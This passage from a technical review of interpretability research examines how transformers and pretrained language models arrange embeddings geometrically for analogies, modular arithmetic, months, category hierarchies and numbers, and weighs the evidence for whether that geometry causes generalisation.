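3. The model adds this to the vector for f that was already there. The sum is close to the unembedding of Paris, so Paris gets the highest score.

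A two-dimensional example illustrates the idea. Let France be (0, −1), Japan (0, 1), Paris (3, −1) and Tokyo (3, 1), with each entity's embedding equal to its unembedding, and let f be (3, 0). France plus f is (3, −1). Its dot product is 10 with Paris, 8 with Tokyo, 1 with France and −1 with Japan, so the model outputs Paris. If attention failed to copy France, the vector would be just f, and Paris and Tokyo would tie at 9. The mapping token therefore selects the second set, within which the source entity determines the item.

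This mechanism generalises because f is the same vector in every question. Nine training examples can determine f, which then gives the tenth answer if the tenth pair has the same offset. The atomic facts must determine the tenth pair's offset, because only they connect the held-out entity in the second set to its neighbours there. A network can most easily handle relation 4,071 in the same way for both sets if the sets have the same shape.

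Minegishi and colleagues check the steps by tracking Dirichlet energy, parallelism, and the attention from f to the source entity, which rises as the ability develops. Dirichlet energy and parallelism measure different properties of different vectors, though they are easy to confuse.

Dirichlet energy measures how close the token embeddings of counterparts such as France and Paris are, not whether the offsets between counterparts match. The mechanism needs matching offsets, and it keeps the energy above zero because each entity is separated from its counterpart by the vector f. To answer "France, f", the model looks up the token embeddings of France and f, but not Paris, and compares the result with the unembeddings. Low energy is therefore evidence about how the two sets are stored, and it is relevant to the model's answer only if the embeddings and unembeddings are arranged alike.

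Parallelism is closer to the computation, because it compares f with the step from France's embedding to Paris's *un*embedding. It rose with the probability of the right answer on both training and held-out examples. But it can be almost as high for wrong pairings, so it is a poor guide to whether the model would choose the right member of the second set. Parallelism also leaves out the matrix that attention applies to France's embedding before the addition, and everything the feed-forward layer adds afterwards. The literal sum works only if these have little effect on the answer.

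A third measurement partly fills the gap. Minegishi and colleagues calculated a ratio that measures how strongly the matrix of their bilinear probe responds to the direction f. It fell from 0.624 to 0.108 during training. If a relation does not depend on f, adding f to an entity moves it to the other set without changing its relational role, as a mapping should. But a probe that did not respond to f at all would also accept false links from one set to the other, such as France to Tokyo.

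These results are all consistent with the mechanism, but none of them come from intervening on it, and Minegishi and colleagues describe their causal evidence as limited.

### Gemma 2, layer by layer

Minegishi and colleagues then looked for the same signs in two pretrained models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The prompt contains a small version of the task. Item 1 has relation *a* to item 2 and relation *b* to item 3. Item 6 has relation *a* to item 4 and relation *b* to item 7. Item 1 corresponds to item 6, and the model has to predict which item corresponds to item 3. The correct answer is item 7, and the smaller model gives it a probability of 74%.

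They measured the Dirichlet energy of the items' hidden states after each layer. To see at which layer the answer emerged, they applied the final unembedding to earlier layers' hidden states, a method called the logit lens. In both models, the energy began to fall in the later layers, and the probability of the right answer rose at about the same point. A plot of the smaller model's hidden states shows corresponding items poorly aligned at layer 7 and clearly aligned at layer 21. Llama models gave similar results. With more items in the prompt, the answer emerged in later layers.

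Minegishi and colleagues see the layers of a pretrained model as repeating what happens in the small model during training. The comparison is loose because the small model stores the correspondence in its embedding table, while Gemma has to build it from the prompt, where the item numbers are arbitrary.

The late alignment may also have a simpler cause. Corresponding items occupy matching places in the prompt. Items 2 and 4 both come just before a comma, and items 3 and 7 both come just before a full stop. Late layers largely prepare the prediction of the next token, so the hidden states of corresponding items could become similar because the same punctuation follows them. Listing the second set's facts in the opposite order would distinguish the two explanations.

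The model's success depends heavily on the prompt's wording. When the researchers wrote the relations in the notation of their small task, the smaller Gemma model gave item 6 a probability of 41% and the correct item 7 only 27%. When they removed the brackets that mark the items, the correct answer got only 9%. They report only the output probabilities for these prompts, not the energy. If the energy fell as much when the model answered wrongly, the fall could hardly explain the right answers.

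They also tested the larger Gemma model on E-KAR, a set of 868 multiple-choice analogies in natural language. The energy between the original pair and the correct option fell with depth, and the probability of the correct option then rose. Here too, comparing the correct option with the incorrect ones would show whether the fall is related to the analogy.

In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) intervened on pretrained models as they answered questions such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to". They kept only questions for which the model knew both facts and could not guess the answer without the first pair. Stopping the last position from attending to "Jane Austen" or "*1984*" in the middle and upper layers made the answers less accurate, while blocking attention to "*Persuasion*" had little effect. The representation of the first pair's second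 entity, here "Jane Austen", therefore seems to carry the relation.

Some of the models' errors came from failing to pass the relation on. In three relations, replacing the first pair with one from a question the model had answered correctly fixed up to 38.4% of the errors. Lee and colleagues then copied the second entity's hidden state onto the word "as", which fixed up to 38.1% of the remaining errors. This second figure is for the best combination of layers they tried, so it somewhat overstates the effect. The experiment shows where the useful information is and that later layers can use it, but not that the information takes the form of an offset.

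### Alignment that training can switch on and off

Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, changed how well a model's vectors aligned by changing the order of its training data. Their models learn that a chair is for resting, that a sofa is for resting, and that a sofa is furniture. The test is whether they also classify the chair as furniture. (The conclusion need not be true. The question is only whether the model transfers it.)

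A model that first learns that chairs and sofas are both for resting tends to give them similar internal vectors, so what it later learns about sofas, such as that they are furniture, also applies to chairs. If it learns that sofas are furniture before it learns that both are for resting, it can fit every fact without making their vectors similar. Xu and colleagues prove this for a simplified one-layer network, but their proof freezes the attention layer during the second stage of training, which rules out late alignment by construction. They also trained GPT-2, a standard transformer, on artificial facts of the same form with nothing frozen.

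| Order of training for GPT-2 | Similarity of the two entities | Correct transfers |
|---|---|---|
| All facts together | 0.995 | 100% |
| Shared property first, category later | 0.80 | 100% |
| Category first, shared property later | 0.43 | 0.7% |

Every model had seen the same facts by the end of training, so comparing them gives better evidence than comparing one model before and after it generalises, although the order of training may affect other things besides alignment. In pretrained models finetuned on everyday facts, the last order again did worst, but more similar vectors did not always go with better results. A Llama model did better with the category last than with everything together (86% against 73%), although its vectors were slightly less similar.

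In the proof, the token embeddings are fixed and at right angles to one another. The alignment arises one step later, when the attention layer multiplies them by a learned matrix. Transferring a property between entities therefore doesn't require aligned token embeddings, just as comparing ranks doesn't require embeddings on a line. Minegishi's model could in principle also work without aligned token embeddings, and training it with frozen embeddings would show whether it can.

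Xu and colleagues also treat two-step chains as a kind of analogy. A model that had learned "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" separately could not infer that A leads to C, because the vector it produced from A did not resemble its input vector for B. Adding facts of the form "B is B" raised GPT-2's accuracy from 0% to 99.7%. Chaining was easy in Minegishi's task, but the training data there contained most of the complete chains.

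### Relations that no single matrix captures

In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) tested the linear form described earlier, o ≈ Ws + b, on pretrained models, mainly GPT-J. For a relation such as "plays the instrument", s is the hidden state for Miles Davis in a middle layer and o is the final hidden state, from which the model predicts "trumpet". This form is more flexible than an offset, which is the special case where W is the identity matrix.

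They estimated W from eight examples per relation by measuring how o responds to small changes in s, then scaled it up by a constant because the estimates were too small. For 48% of the 47 relations, the resulting map gave the same answer as the full model for most subjects. The offset alone did worse. So did the same method applied to the subject's token embedding, which suggests that the early layers add much of the information the map needs. They also used W in reverse to calculate how to change the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would output "guitar", which gives the linear account some causal support. But for other relations, such as a company's chief executive, the linear map often failed where the model answered correctly.

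In *Non-linear relational composition in large language models*, McCoy, Webb and Leshinskaya (2025) examined where linear maps for relations fail. They report that a relation generalises better when the model retrieves the facts accurately and when the entities are similar in meaning. *Relational composition during attribute retrieval in GPT is not purely linear*, an abstract of the same findings, uses the colour of a banana in GPT-J as an example. On their account, a map for "has colour" estimated from fruit should work better for other fruit than for vehicles, because the relation's effect depends partly on the entity it is applied to. If the relation were one linear operation, the map should work equally well for both.

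This is unsurprising given how Hernandez and colleagues calculate W. They measure the response to small changes, which gives the slope of the model's function near the examples. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance, so even if the function is strongly curved, a linear map fitted to bananas and lemons can be accurate for limes but poor for lorries. A good linear fit within one group of entities is therefore weak evidence that the model applies the same operation to every group.

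Minegishi's small task could not have revealed this kind of dependence. Its entities have no meaning apart from their relations, and the second set is built as an exact copy of the first, so a single offset is enough. Accuracy drops when the experimenters add noise to the match. Natural analogies usually match only in part and often connect things as different as the solar system and the atom.

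## Whether the arrangement forms before or after the model generalises

A ring of embeddings that appears only after a network answers every test question correctly cannot have made those answers correct, but an arrangement that appears earlier might have. Researchers can therefore test the causal claim by checking the timing, which requires only copies of the network saved at intervals during training. The results so far are mixed. In Singh's experiment, the embeddings formed a line as the model's accuracy rose. Xu and colleagues got their models to transfer properties by aligning the entities beforehand, and Noroozizadeh's networks could fit a lookup table well before a geometry formed.

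The test can go wrong when the measure misses an arrangement that already exists. Suppose a circle occupies two directions of the embedding space, and leftovers from memorisation occupy 110 others, each with twice the variance of either circle direction. The circle then holds 0.9% of the total variance, and a plot of the leading principal components won't show it. A matrix that projects onto the circle's two directions still recovers it exactly. If weight decay later removes the leftovers, the circle will seem to form at that point, although the network may have been using it for a long time.

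*Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) found that whether structure seems to form before generalisation can depend on the order in which the answers are listed. The study used 60 transformers trained on multiplication modulo a prime. Multiplication becomes addition if the numbers are listed as powers of a suitable base. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. The number 3 is one place from the start and 2 is two places, so 3 × 2 is three places from the start, which is 6. Sivasankar scored how many hidden units had the same strongest wave, once with the answers ordered by powers and once in numerical order. With the power order, the score rose above a threshold and stayed there for 500 steps in 19 of the 20 networks trained modulo 97, and in 17 of those it did so before the network generalised. With numerical order, it did so in 11 networks,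 and in only one before generalisation. Both scores used the same activations, so the difference came from the order alone.

The waves' appearance before generalisation is also weak evidence that they cause it. Across these and some related tasks, all 179 networks that generalised had memorised their training sets first, on average with a longer lead than the waves had. Anything that changes while a network fits its training data will therefore precede generalisation. The time at which the waves appeared was also only weakly correlated with when a network generalised (rank correlation 0.18). Sivasankar had earlier presented such a lead as causal but has withdrawn the claim.

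### Symmetry first, visible geometry last

Hwang and Park argue that symmetry drives generalisation and that the geometry forms afterwards. They define a symmetry as a rule that connects the answers to different questions. They trained one-layer transformers with 128-dimensional embeddings on three families of tasks.

| Task family | What the network predicts | Training share | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
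| Modular arithmetic | the result of an operation modulo 113 | 30% | x + y = y + x, and (x + y) + z = x + (y + z) |
| Graph metric completion | the number of links on the shortest path between two nodes | 80% | d(a, c) = d(a, b) + d(b, c) if b is on a shortest path from a to c |
| Comparison | how two people compare in age, height or weight | 20% | if a < b and b < c, then a < c |

The first family has six operations, including subtraction and multiplication. Subtraction isn't commutative, so its test uses the identity x − (−y) = y − (−x) instead. The second has six graphs, including a path and a cycle of 64 nodes and a seven-dimensional hypercube. In the third, the people fill a grid of attribute values, with 49 people for two attributes and 27 for three.

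They measure violations from the network's outputs. Each output is a probability distribution over answers, and they compare two distributions p and q by the symmetric KL divergence,

½[KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)]

which is zero when p and q are the same. For commutativity, p is the prediction for (a, b) and q the prediction for (b, a). For graphs, they combine the predictions for d(a, b) and d(b, c) into a distribution for their sum, as one would for two dice, and compare it with the prediction for d(a, c).

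For comparisons, the symmetry measure uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "greater" to that of "less", and requires them to add up. If the log-odds are 2 for Alice over Bob and 1 for Bob over Carol, they should be 3 for Alice over Carol, a probability of 95%. A network that gives 1 instead, or 73%, still ranks Alice above Carol but has a violation of 0.22. The requirement is therefore stricter than transitivity. If the log-odds add up for every three people, each person can be assigned a score so that the log-odds for any pair equal the difference between their scores. These scores are positions on a line, so in this task the symmetry measure already detects a linear geometry, but in the answers instead of the embeddings.

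Training went through three stages. The network first memorised its training examples. In the second stage, test accuracy reached 100% as the violations fell. Finally, the embeddings collapsed into fewer dimensions, and their PCA plots showed rings, lines or grids. Hwang and Park attribute this final stage mainly to weight decay, which favours small embeddings among those that obey the symmetry. They count each principal component that holds more than 1% of the variance as a dimension. They acknowledge that the geometry can arise near the end of the second stage, but usually becomes visible only once the number of dimensions has dropped.

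### What a low violation means

For each task, the researchers ran 20 networks from different random seeds and plotted the violations at various points in training. Networks with violations below a soft threshold reliably had perfect test accuracy, while those above it did not. They call this a predictive criterion. According to the main text, a point's colour marks whether the run eventually solves the task, which would support calling it predictive. According to the appendix, which has companion plots of the largest single violation, the colour marks whether the run has solved the task by that epoch. In that case, the plots show only that low violation and perfect accuracy occur together.

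Generalisation and low symmetry violations would have to occur together in any case. A network that answers everything correctly and confidently gives the same answer to 5 + 9 and 9 + 5, so it must have low violations. Symmetry alone is not enough for generalisation, since a network that ignores its input also treats 5 + 9 and 9 + 5 alike, but symmetry combined with the memorised training answers is enough.

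*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) has a formula for how far commutativity alone extends the training data. If the training set contains a random share p of the sums modulo m, the expected share of the table that is either in it or a reversal of something in it is

p/m + (1 − 1/m)(2p − p²)

If the training set contains 30% of the sums modulo 113, commutativity raises the share with known answers to 51%. Associativity supplies practically all the rest. A missing sum a + c can be found by splitting a into x + y, which can be done in 113 ways. A split gives the answer if x + y, y + c and x + (y + c) are all known, which has a probability of about 0.51³, or 13%. On average, 15 of the 113 splits work. The training answers and the two symmetries therefore determine practically the whole table, so a network that has memorised those answers and obeys both symmetries generalises.

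We should therefore expect the threshold whether or not symmetry has any causal effect. Symmetry violation measures behaviour, so a measure of the network's internals could be more informative. Barez and colleagues reserve the term "progress measure" for a quantity defined on a model's internals, which can track a mechanism before behaviour changes.

Obeying the symmetries doesn't force the embeddings into a geometric arrangement either. A lookup table of all 12,769 sums is commutative and associative, even if its keys are random. Hwang and Park give proofs that symmetry leads to geometry, but these assume much of the result. The proof for modular addition starts with the numbers already on a closed loop, and the proof for comparisons starts with the items already in order on a line.

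### Penalties for breaking the rules

The better evidence is that penalising symmetry violations during training speeds up generalisation more than favouring compact embeddings, for example by penalising the sum of the embedding matrix's singular values. This held for modular addition, a lattice graph and comparisons with two attributes. The network that generalised without weight decay did so up to a hundred times sooner with a symmetry penalty. Its task was easier, though, because 80% of the sums were in the training data, and commutativity alone extends that to 96% of the table.

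A symmetry penalty can give away answers. When 5 + 9 is a training example and 9 + 5 is not, penalising any difference between the two predictions has nearly the same effect as adding 9 + 5 to the training set. For graphs, Hwang and Park use the true distances to choose triples in which b lies on a shortest path from a to c. If d(a, b) is 3 and d(b, c) is 4, then d(a, c) could be anything from 1 to 7, but the penalty supplies the correct value, 7. They also choose the comparison triples by true rank, but this gives away less, because log-odds that are differences between scores add up regardless of the order of the people.

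Howe (2026), in *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, ran a version without this leak. The networks added modulo 97, and an extra training term pulled together the final hidden states for (a, b) and (b, a), but only when both were already in the training set. About 31% of the training examples had such a partner. The term therefore gave the network no new answers, yet all 15 runs generalised, at a median of 2.7 times the usual speed. Symmetry can help, then, even when it reveals nothing about the test questions. (Ordinary training was just as fast when Howe held the overall size of the weights at its best value, so this is one way among several to speed things up.)

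The comparison with geometry penalties is also uneven, because a commutativity penalty is specific to the task, whereas a penalty on singular values favours compact embeddings of any shape. A fairer comparison would include a penalty that pulls the embeddings towards the right shape, or one that enforces a wrong symmetry. Howe's experiments in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) come close to the second. They kept the form of the extra term the same and varied only which examples it pulled together.

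| Examples pulled together | Runs that generalised within 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|
| none | 10 of 10 |
| (a, b) and (b, a) | 15 of 15 |
| same a + b | 22 of 30 |
| same a − b | 14 of 15 |
| a in the same band of ten, and b too | 1 of 15 |
| random groups | 0 of 20 |

Networks trained with grouping by a − b generalised almost every time, though no faster than usual. That grouping is wrong for addition, but a network can compute a − b from the same circles as a + b. Grouping by bands of ten nearly always prevented generalisation. It is just as orderly and learnable, but it needs features that circles don't readily provide. Howe concludes that an imposed structure has to be compatible with the features the network needs for the task. This supports a role for the circles, but it is indirect evidence about token embeddings, because the extra term acted on hidden states at the last position.

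### Earlier signs of the circle

Several studies of modular addition found relevant structure before generalisation. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies their network used from its output scores at successive points in training. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, removing them raised the loss on the training examples by increasing amounts, so the network was coming to rely on those frequencies even for sums it had memorised. Test loss fell only afterwards, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, while weight decay removed the memorised solution. They identified the frequencies by studying the finished network, as is usual for progress measures. Still, because this is an ablation rather than a plot, it is the best evidence against the idea that the circuit forms last.

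Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, examined the token embeddings of a feed-forward network trained to add modulo 53. Faint diagonal bands appeared in a heatmap of the embeddings' cosine similarities at epoch 300, when training accuracy peaked, and were clearer by epoch 450, when test accuracy began to rise. When Salah and Yevick froze the embeddings at their random starting values, the bands never formed and the network didn't grok, but they did not control for the reduction in trainable parameters.

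Howe tracked both embeddings and hidden states, and reports that structure formed before generalisation in all 95 runs. Only 51 of those runs generalised, so the other 44 satisfy the claim trivially. A run met the criterion for structure if either its eight strongest frequencies held more than 45% of the embeddings' Fourier power or its hidden states for unseen sums had begun to cluster by correct answer. A run could therefore qualify with no change in its embeddings. A more telling result is that no run exceeded 80% of Fourier power without also generalising.

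Measures of overall shape show less clearly which comes first. In *How to Tame Grokking* (2026), the effective dimension of the hidden states stayed high for most of training, then fell sharply around when the model generalised. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports steadier change, with 5% to 50% of the improvement in representations of test data coming before test accuracy began to rise sharply.

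These results are consistent if the circle forms gradually while memorised components are still present, and becomes easy to see once weight decay has removed them. Hwang and Park's third stage would then be this removal. For modular addition, at least, the network may still have needed a messier ring to generalise, even though a clean one appears late. Repeating an ablation like Nanda's during training on graph distances and comparisons would show whether the same is true for those tasks.

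### Order without a rule

Embeddings can also become ordered before a network has learned any rule. In *Context Staircase*, Yao, Hang and Xu (2026) trained small networks with small starting weights and found that the early embeddings followed a simple statistic, the distribution of answers that each token appears with.

Counting which answers appear with each number is enough to produce structured embeddings. In ordinary addition of the numbers 1 to 20, the number 5 appears with the answers 6 to 25, and 6 appears with 7 to 26. They share 19 of their 20 answers, so the cosine similarity of their answer distributions is 0.95. For 5 and 15 it is 0.5. The similarity falls steadily as the numbers get further apart, and after 100 epochs the embeddings lay in numerical order. In multiplication, 2 and 4 have a similarity of 0.5, while 2 and 3 have 0.3 and 4 and 5 have 0.2, so the embeddings formed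 clusters such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, or 3, 6 and 12.

Small starting weights explain why this statistic comes first. The update to a token's embedding is a sum of terms. The simplest term depends only on the token and the answer, and each further token that a term takes into account multiplies it by another embedding. When embeddings are small, the terms involving more tokens are therefore even smaller. They catch up as the embeddings grow, so the arrangement later comes to reflect combinations of tokens. Yao and colleagues saw a similar sequence in a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. The embedding similarities among its 200 most frequent tokens quickly came to match the similarities between the distributions of words that follow those tokens, but the match weakened as training continued.

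An arrangement should make us more suspicious in some tasks than in others. We can apply the same reasoning to the other experiments by asking how much we could learn from a tally of the answers for each item.

| Task | What the tally reveals |
|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | the full order |
| Comparisons between randomly chosen people | roughly the full order, from how often each person wins |
| Comparisons between neighbours only | which two items are at the ends |
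| Distances along a path | how far a node is from the middle, but not on which side |
| Distances around a cycle | nothing |
| Modular addition | nothing |

In Hwang and Park's comparison task (second row), the networks trained on a random 20% of the comparisons, so embeddings in order of height might reflect win rates rather than transitivity. In Singh's task (third row), win rates cannot explain the order of the middle items, so the line in Singh's model is better evidence of inference.

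In modular addition, every number appears equally often with every answer. The early embeddings in *Context Staircase* all pointed in nearly the same direction, and a ring formed only later, when the updates also depended on the other number in the sum. But in a sum of two numbers, a token's answers for each possible other number make up its entire row of the addition table. Yao and colleagues trained on every sum, so their ring could form from the complete table without the model having to infer any missing answers.

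The ring wasn't enough to solve the task either. A network with attention but no feed-forward layer also developed embeddings with a clear structure that matched the table. It never learned to add, even on the sums it was trained on, apparently because attention alone could not turn the arrangement into answers. A feed-forward network with embeddings frozen at random values learned faster at first than one with trainable embeddings, since its tokens were easy to tell apart from the start. This network only had to fit the table, whereas Salah and Yevick's frozen network, which failed, had to answer sums it had never seen.

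## Months, weekdays and numbers in pretrained language models

The small networks that arranged numbers in circles were trained on a single artificial task. Pretrained language models learn from ordinary text, which often mentions months and weekdays but seldom involves arithmetic with them. Singh looked for months arranged along a line in Qwen2.5-1.5B and found only a weak correlation, but other pretrained models do arrange months and weekdays in circles.

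In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles in the hidden states of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, with the days and months in calendar order. They also gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekday questions right | Month questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
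| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Guessing would get about 7 and 12 right. GPT-2 therefore has the circles and cannot do the arithmetic.

In the other two models, Engels and colleagues intervened on the hidden state at the word for the day or month. They moved it to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the other day's entire hidden state. The models evidently read the day from that plane, but they could do so from any seven distinct points, so the experiment doesn't show that they add by moving around the circle.

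### Twelve months from word counts

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the circle from how often months appear near each other in text. The derivation starts from a table of scores for pairs of words. These scores are close to the pointwise mutual information that explained the parallelograms of word vectors. Methods such as word2vec approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of this table, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

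Suppose that the score for two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and March score the same as November and January. Let the score be 0.6 for a month with itself, 0.5 for neighbours, 0.4 for months two apart, and so on down to 0 for months six apart (these numbers are invented). January's row of the table is then

0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5

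February's row is the same list moved one place to the right, and so on through the year. A matrix with this property is circulant.

Now give month m the value cos(30°m), counting January as 0. Multiplying by the table replaces each month's value with a sum over all the months, weighted by their scores. The months d places before and after month m have the same score, and their values add up to

cos(30°(m − d)) + cos(30°(m + d)) = 2 cos(30°d) cos(30°m)

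This is month m's own value times a number that depends only on d. The whole table therefore multiplies every month's value by the same amount:

0.6 + 2(0.5 × 0.87 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.87) = 1.49

So the wave is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.49. The sine wave has the same eigenvalue, and the argument also works for waves that repeat several times a year.

| Cycles per year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
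|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 3.60 | 1.49 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |

The wave with no cycles has the same value for every month, so PCA removes it when it subtracts the average. The once-a-year cosine and sine hold 83% of the remaining variance. They place month m at about

(0.5 cos(30°m), 0.5 sin(30°m))

which is a circle with the months 30° apart. Any scores that depend only on the interval produce waves. For the once-a-year wave to come first, the scores also have to fall off smoothly with the interval, and Karkada and colleagues found that the real ones roughly do.

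In word embeddings trained on English Wikipedia, about 2.7 billion words, the months formed the predicted circle. The principal components were computed without "May" because it is also a verb. The months' hidden states in Gemma 2 2B had a similar shape, which became more circular from layer to layer when the prompt made clear that "May" meant the month.

The circle does not require months to appear together. Karkada and colleagues set the score of every pair of months to zero, as if months co-occurred only by chance, and 1,000-dimensional embeddings still put them in a circle in the right order. The information came from how often each month appears with other words. "Ski", for example, appears with "December" more than with "August". Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to recover the order, while adding number words such as "one" and "two" did not help.

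As with king and queen, the embeddings recover a relation between two words without direct information about the pair. But a table of word embeddings cannot answer questions about dates, so finding the same circle in a language model is not evidence that the model can reason about the calendar.

Other findings in pretrained models need similar caution. Years don't wrap around as months do, so Karkada and colleagues predict that they form an open curve, like the horseshoes in the voting data, with waves as its principal components. They also prove that a linear probe can estimate a year from the first few of these waves, so word counts alone would also produce a successful probe for dates. The curve from Wikipedia has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss the wars that those years break the symmetry.

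*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other kinds of symmetry. It predicts that learned embeddings of major and minor chords contain the circle of fifths.

These derivations do not cover everything a nonlinear network might learn. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) uses artificial data about months to compare autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input through a narrow middle layer. Autoencoders with and without a nonlinear step learned similar arrangements when the middle layer had two or three dimensions, but different ones when it had more, such as eight.

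### Trees from the same counts

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, apply the same reasoning to categories. Using WordNet, a database that links each noun to a more general one, they find that word co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the number of links between the words.

One of their examples is a small tree in which organisms divide into plants and animals, plants into flowers and trees, and animals into birds and fish. For simplicity, let the score be 1 for a word with itself and halve with every link. Three of the table's eigenvectors are then

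| Organism | Plant | Flower | Tree | Animal | Bird | Fish | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.75 |

We can check the top row at "plant". The word itself contributes 1, flower and tree add 0.5 each, animal subtracts 0.25, and bird and fish subtract 0.125 each, for a total of 1.5. (Another eigenvector has a larger eigenvalue, about 2.6, but it is positive for every word and doesn't separate the branches.) The broad division between plants and animals therefore accounts for more of the variance than the finer divisions within them. Nava and Wyart prove that, in a regular binary tree, this coarse-to-fine order holds for any positive score that falls with distance.

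They found the pattern in word2vec-style embeddings and in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B. In both, the leading directions matched the predicted ones much better than they did with shuffled words. Their model also approximately reproduces an earlier finding by Park and colleagues, that the step from a general concept to a more specific one is nearly at right angles to the general concept's vector. Park and colleagues had justified this by its function, since it would let a model change "bird" to "fish" without affecting "animal".

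Nava and Wyart conclude that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their results support the weaker claim that word counts are enough to produce such a geometry without a special mechanism for hierarchies. Training a language model to predict text might still strengthen a geometry that helps with prediction, and a model can use the geometry whatever its origin.

### The embeddings of numbers

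Token embeddings can be studied more directly for numbers, because many models have a single token for each number up to several hundred. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found spikes in the Fourier power of these embeddings at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined. Older word embeddings had the same spikes. The frequencies of numbers in text also had them, presumably because round numbers are so common.

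Number embeddings can have a Fourier spike at period 10 without encoding the last digit in a form that a linear probe can read. Fu and colleagues trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same text, then scored how well linear probes recovered the last digit from each network's embeddings, with 0 as chance and 100 as perfect. The transformer's embeddings scored 85. Those of an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, had more Fourier power at period 10 but scored no better than chance.

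The discrepancy arises because the power depends on how far apart the average embeddings for the ten last digits are, but not on how widely the numbers that share a last digit scatter around their average. If 7, 17 and 27 are further from one another than the average for numbers ending in 7 is from the average for numbers ending in 8, the groups can overlap despite a large spike. Fu and colleagues also replaced every number in the transformer's training text with a random one, preserving only how often each number appeared overall. The spikes remained, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance.

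*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether pretrained embeddings help a network learn to add. A small GPT-2 trained from scratch on sums of numbers up to 260 got fewer than 60% of the test sums right. With number embeddings taken from a pretrained model and kept frozen during training, it got all of them right.

This is close to the control proposed earlier for path-finding, in which a network trains with its embeddings frozen in a successful model's arrangement. The better network had no more trainable parameters than the worse one, so extra capacity can't explain its success. The result is good evidence that the information in a model's token embeddings can affect how well it generalises. It doesn't show that the waves were responsible, because pretrained embeddings also contain other information about numbers,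 such as their approximate size. To test this, researchers could remove the waves and keep the rest, or give each number another number's vector.

### Helices and addition

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add numbers from 0 to 99. They describe the hidden state for a number a as a matrix C times a list of nine quantities: a itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of four periods T,

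cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, so a line combined with several circles is called a generalised helix. The numbers 14 and 24 have the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, but they differ along the line and are 36° apart on the circle with period 100.

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the helix after the first layer instead of in the token embeddings, because earlier work had shown that the first layer matters for numbers. Their interventions also worked much better after that layer than before it, so the first layer computes part of the usable helix.

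One test of whether GPT-J uses the helix replaces the hidden state of the first number in a sum with the fitted helix point for another number, then measures how much the score of the new correct answer rises. For comparison, the test was also run with the other number's real hidden state, the first nine principal components of that state, and a fitted polynomial with as many terms as the helix. The figures below are for the best layer.

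| Task | Real hidden state | Nine components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the real hidden state. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. This is strong evidence that GPT-J's later layers use the helix to add. In the last three tasks, the nine principal components did better than the helix, so the hidden states probably contain useful structure that the helix leaves out.

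At the last position of the prompt, the hidden state comes to resemble the helix point for the answer, a + b. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 mostly build this point, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into a prediction. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the computation that combines the two helices into one. The clock and pizza algorithms both use circles but differ in this step, so calling the models' method a clock is a hypothesis about a computation that nobody has yet explained.

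### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers calendar questions by adding numbers rather than by moving round a circle of months. To find the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February.

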